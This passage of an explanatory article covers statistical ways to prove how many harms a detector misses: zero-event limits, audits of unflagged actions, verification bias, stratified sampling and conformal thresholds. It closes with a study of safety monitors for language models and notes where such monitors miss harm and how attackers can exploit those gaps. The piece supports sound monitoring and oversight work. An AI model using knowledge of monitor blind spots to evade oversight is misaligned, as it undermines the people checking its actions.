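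Drug regulators use the same rule. Some side effects never appear in a drug's trials and are discovered only through reports from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to describe the frequency of such effects with the 3/n limit from the trials, and advises against calculating it from the reports. The limit can make a side effect look more common than it is. An effect absent from a trial of 1,000 patients gets a limit of 3 in 1,000, even if it affects one person in a million. But the limit is valid, whereas a rate calculated from reports depends on the unknown share of cases that go unreported, as in log B.

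### Auditing unflagged actions

Now suppose nobody has recorded the outcomes in log A, so a reviewer has to investigate each action to learn whether it did harm. The company reviews all 10,000 flagged actions and finds the 400 harmful ones. It then reviews 3,000 of the 890,000 unflagged actions, chosen at random, and finds no harm. The unflagged actions include 50 harmful ones, but the sample had an 84 percent chance of missing them all.

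By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged actions could be harmful. That would be 890 missed harms, so the company can conclude only that

recall ≥ 400 / (400 + 890) = 31%.

To show a recall of 80 percent, the company has to rule out more than 100 missed harms. This takes 3 × 890,000 / 100, or about 27,000 reviews, with no harm found. The limit rises with each harm the reviewers find, from 3/n with none to about 4.7/n with one and about 6.3/n with two.

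| Unflagged actions reviewed | Harms found | Missed harms, at most | Proven recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 890 | 31% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1,410 | 22% |
| 27,000 | 0 | 99 | 80% |
| 27,000 | 1 | 156 | 72% |
| 27,000 | 2 | 208 | 66% |

The larger audit would probably fail to prove that recall is at least 80 percent, even though the detector's true recall is 89 percent. With 50 missed harms among the unflagged actions, a sample of 27,000 has only a 21 percent chance of containing none of them. For a four-in-five chance of proving that recall is at least 80 percent, the company would need to review roughly 160,000 unflagged actions.

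The company also has to fix the size of the audit in advance, unless it uses a method designed for repeated checks. If it keeps adding reviews until the result looks good enough, the true confidence will be lower than 95 percent. These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every harm they look at. If they notice only half, the upper limits on missed harm from a clean audit double, and 3,000 reviews show only that recall is at least 18 percent.

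### When reviewers see only flagged cases

Many companies review little beyond what their detector flags. If the company had reviewed only the 10,000 flagged actions, it would have known only about harms the detector caught, and recall would have seemed to be 100 percent. Statisticians call this *partial verification bias*. It does not affect *precision*, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, because calculating precision requires no information about unflagged actions. Precision here is 400 in 10,000, or 4 percent.

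*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) describes 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors checked only 471 of them with an invasive test that shows for certain whether the coronary arteries are narrowed.

| | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 195 | 232 |
| Negative scan | 5 | 39 |

Among the patients who had the invasive test, the scan found 195 of 200 cases, a recall of 97.5 percent. But only 44 of the tested patients had a negative scan, although 47 percent of all patients did.

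Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the missing results are missing at random (MAR), which here means that the choice of patients for the invasive test depended only on the scan result. The patients with a negative scan who had the invasive test then represent those who did not. Let F be 1 for a positive scan and 0 for a negative one, and let R be 1 for patients who had the invasive test. Then

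recall = Pr(F = 1) × Pr(Y = 1 | F = 1, R = 1) / [Pr(F = 1) × Pr(Y = 1 | F = 1, R = 1) + Pr(F = 0) × Pr(Y = 1 | F = 0, R = 1)].

With these numbers, recall is (0.53 × 0.457) / (0.53 × 0.457 + 0.47 × 0.114), or 82 percent. Because the 0.114 comes from only five patients out of 44, recall could be anywhere from about 68 to 93 percent by chance alone. Doctors may also have considered symptoms that the data don't include, in which case MAR fails. Arifin and Yusof mention methods for that situation, which assume a range for how much more often sick patients get the invasive test and use it to calculate a range for recall.

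A company that selects unflagged cases for review at random doesn't have to assume that labels are missing at random (MAR), because the selection procedure guarantees it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies this design for algorithms that search medical records for a disease. Reviewers check every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others. If they check m of N unflagged patients, each missed case they find counts as N/m missed cases. In simulations, analysis without this weighting overstated recall by 13 percentage points on average, while the weighted estimate was within half a point of the true value.

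Tang and colleagues also give an exact limit for audits that find no missed cases. For the 3,000 reviews above, the limit is 1,091 missed harms, which gives a guaranteed recall of at least 27 percent. This is lower than 31 percent because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error in each direction.

They then tried the design on an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer. Clinicians had reviewed every patient's chart, so the researchers knew the true recall, which was 63 percent for cancers that returned within three years. They repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged patients, and 95 percent of the recall estimates fell between 45 and 87 percent. Random selection removes the bias, but estimates from small samples are still imprecise. When a separate simulation made reviewers slightly more likely to select patients who had the disease, the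 estimates of recall became biased and the confidence intervals less reliable.

In basketball, reviewers choose which unflagged cases to report. After close games, the National Basketball Association (NBA) reviews every foul that referees called in the last two minutes, but publishes only the non-calls its reviewers consider important. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) counts 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls in the reports on 223 games. The referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 fouls, or 78 percent. If the reports list only 60 percent of missed fouls, the share called falls to 68 percent. The lower limit on this share is 2.4 percent, which is too low to be useful.

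A company that reviews every flag and relies on users to report everything else has no evidence that its detector's recall is high. If the detector catches 400 harms and misses 50, and users report 10 of those 50, the company can conclude only that recall is at most 400 in 410, or about 98 percent.

### Estimating recall on Reddit

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because accuracy can be misleadingly high when violations are rare. They built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones.

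The researchers also estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed (recall) in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. Recall ranged from 9.9 percent in r/politics to 83.6 percent in r/legaladvice. These figures are upper limits because the researchers, who lacked complete records of the removed comments, counted every removal as a personal attack. This probably inflates the figure for r/legaladvice most, since moderators there also remove many off-topic comments.

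To reduce the number of comments that people had to label, Wei and colleagues used *stratified sampling*:

1. Train a classifier to predict which comments are attacks, and use its scores to sort the visible comments into eight groups of equal size.
2. Label 50 random comments from each group.
3. Use these results to decide how to divide the remaining labels, with more for groups where attacks are neither very rare nor very common.
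4. Average the groups' rates of attack, weighted by group size.

A poor classifier makes the method less efficient, but it can't bias the result, because people supply all the labels. To estimate the share of attacks to within 20 percent of its value, the method would need 15 to 42 percent fewer labels than random sampling. In r/politics, for example, it would need 1,033 labels instead of 1,401.

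In these communities, between 1.5 and 7 percent of visible comments were attacks, but only 0.006 percent of the unflagged actions in log A are harmful. When harm is this rare, stratified sampling can even weaken a guarantee, because it can leave too few reviews for the actions with low scores. Suppose that 45 of the 50 missed harms are among the 20,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores. If the company uses 20,000 of its 27,000 reviews on these, it will find all 45, but it will have only 7,000 reviews left for the other 870,000 actions. If those reviews find no harm, there could still be 373 more missed harms, so the proven recall is 400/(400 + 45 + 373), or 49 percent. Finding one or two harms in a purely random sample of 27,000 would have proved a recall of 66 to 72 percent.

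### Setting a threshold from known harms

If a company already has a collection of harmful actions, it can use them to set the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector scores each action, with higher scores meaning more danger. The company takes m harmful actions that it didn't use for training and flags any action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the m.

*Conformal prediction*, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to the output of any model, supplies the argument. The next harmful action is *exchangeable* with the known ones if all m + 1 could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The chance that the next one has the lowest score of all is then at most

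1 / (m + 1).

With 19 known harms, the detector has at most a 5 percent chance of missing the next one, and with 99, at most a 1 percent chance. With only 18, the limit is 5.3 percent, so the company could guarantee 95 percent recall only by flagging everything. With more harms, the company can ignore a few of the lowest scores. Setting the threshold at the kth lowest score among m known harms gives a limit of k/(m + 1), so with the 450 harms in log A, the company can use the 22nd lowest score and still guarantee 95 percent recall.

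*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims for this kind of guarantee when an AI model judges a car's planned path from a camera image. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) decides when to steer a robot with language using a threshold set from harmful examples alone, meaning those in which steering makes the robot perform worse.

With 19 examples, the 5 percent miss rate holds only on average over all the sets of 19 harms that the company might have collected. For any one set, there is a 38 percent chance (0.95¹⁹) that the detector's true miss rate is above 5 percent, and a 14 percent chance that it is above 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 percent, the company needs 59 harms, and for at most 1 percent it needs 299. These numbers come from the zero-event formula, which applies because a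 threshold at the lowest score among the m known harms misses none of them.

The harms must also be separate from the training data, because a detector tends to give high scores to examples it was trained on. If the company trains on 50 of the 90 incidents in log B, the remaining 40 are enough for the average guarantee at 95 percent, but not for the stronger version or for 99 percent. Log C has no harms, so a company can use it to limit false alarms but not missed harm.

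The guarantee does not limit false alarms or the damage from missed harms. If one of the 19 known harms looks ordinary, its score will be low and the detector will flag most safe actions too. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that a bound on how often a method errs does not automatically bound how much damage its errors do. Suppose the 50 harmful deletions in log A are severe and the other 400 harms are mild. A detector that misses 22 of the 450 harms meets the 95 percent target, but all 22 could be deletions, which would be 44 percent of the severe harms. A separate guarantee for severe harms would require at least 19 severe examples.

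### A test on language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models as they generate text. A second model, the verifier, scores the text for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to limit either missed detections or false alarms, on average or with high confidence.

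The tests of the limit on missed detections used only mathematics problems, with a wrong answer counting as "unsafe". Of the two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26 percent. The share of wrong answers that went undetected stayed within the chosen limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude.

For harmful conversations, the researchers instead limited false alarms and measured how much harm the monitor caught. It caught nearly all of the harm on a dataset where the verifier had trained on similar examples. With a general-purpose verifier, it caught less than 80 percent in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies. For the mathematics problems, the researchers also tried a score that took less computation, based on the writing model's confidence in its own words. With false alarms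 limited to about 30 percent, this score caught around half of the wrong answers, while a separate verifier caught over 90 percent. A guarantee on one kind of error can't make up for a weak score, which will make more errors of the other kind.

The simple threshold performed about as well as a more complex method that can limit only false alarms, and it raised correct alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. Errors were common in these tests, and even Claude got one problem in ten wrong, which is 200 times the rate of harm in log A. The results are therefore good evidence that these guarantees work when unsafe examples are plentiful, but weaker evidence for rare harm, where a company may have only a few dozen examples for calibration.

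### When the gate has already removed some harms

Log A contains only the harms that got past the gate. If the new detector works behind the same gate and nothing else changes, future harms will resemble the logged ones and the guarantee holds. If the company replaces the gate with the detector, the detector must also detect harms that the gate would have blocked.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 blocked actions would have been harmful. The logged harms are only 8 percent of the 5,450 that the detector must catch. If it misses 5 percent of harms like the logged ones and 30 percent of the others, it will miss 28 percent overall. The 5 percent estimate can also be too high. If the gate mainly stops blatant harm, the detector may catch nearly all of it, which would put the true miss rate below 5 percent.

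If the gate decides only from recorded features and sometimes lets each kind of action through, the company can correct the threshold with inverse-probability weights. Suppose 400 of the logged harms come from a kind of action that the gate never blocks, and 50 from a kind that it blocks 95 percent of the time. Each of the 50 then represents 20 harms, for a total of 1,400. A threshold that misses 5 of the 400 and 15 of the 50 seems to miss 20 in 450, or 4.4 percent. The weighted figure is

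(5 + 15 × 20) / (400 + 50 × 20) = 22%.

The company therefore has to lower the threshold. The limit k/(m + 1) becomes

(weight of the missed harms + w) / (weight of all logged harms + w),

where w is the weight of the next harm. In the worst case w is 20, so for a 5 percent limit the missed harms can have a total weight of at most 51. The threshold can miss two of the heavily weighted harms and 11 of the others, for example. The weights also make the log less informative. By a standard formula, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, these 450 harms provide about as much information as 96 equally weighted ones.

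*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* notes that extensions of conformal prediction to non-exchangeable data generally come with weaker guarantees. Weighting avoids this weakening only if the weights are correct. They will be wrong if the gate also uses information outside the log, and nobody can calculate them for incident reports when reporting rates vary in unknown ways. Attackers who discover what the detector misses will also change the mix of harms in ways past logs don't reflect.

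Without overlap, weighting cannot correct for the kinds of harm that the gate always blocks, because the log contains no examples of them. The company could run a random sample of blocked actions in an isolated copy of its systems until it had enough harmful ones to set a threshold. If 5 percent of blocked actions are harmful, it would have to run about 380 to collect 19 harmful ones and about 2,000 to collect 99.
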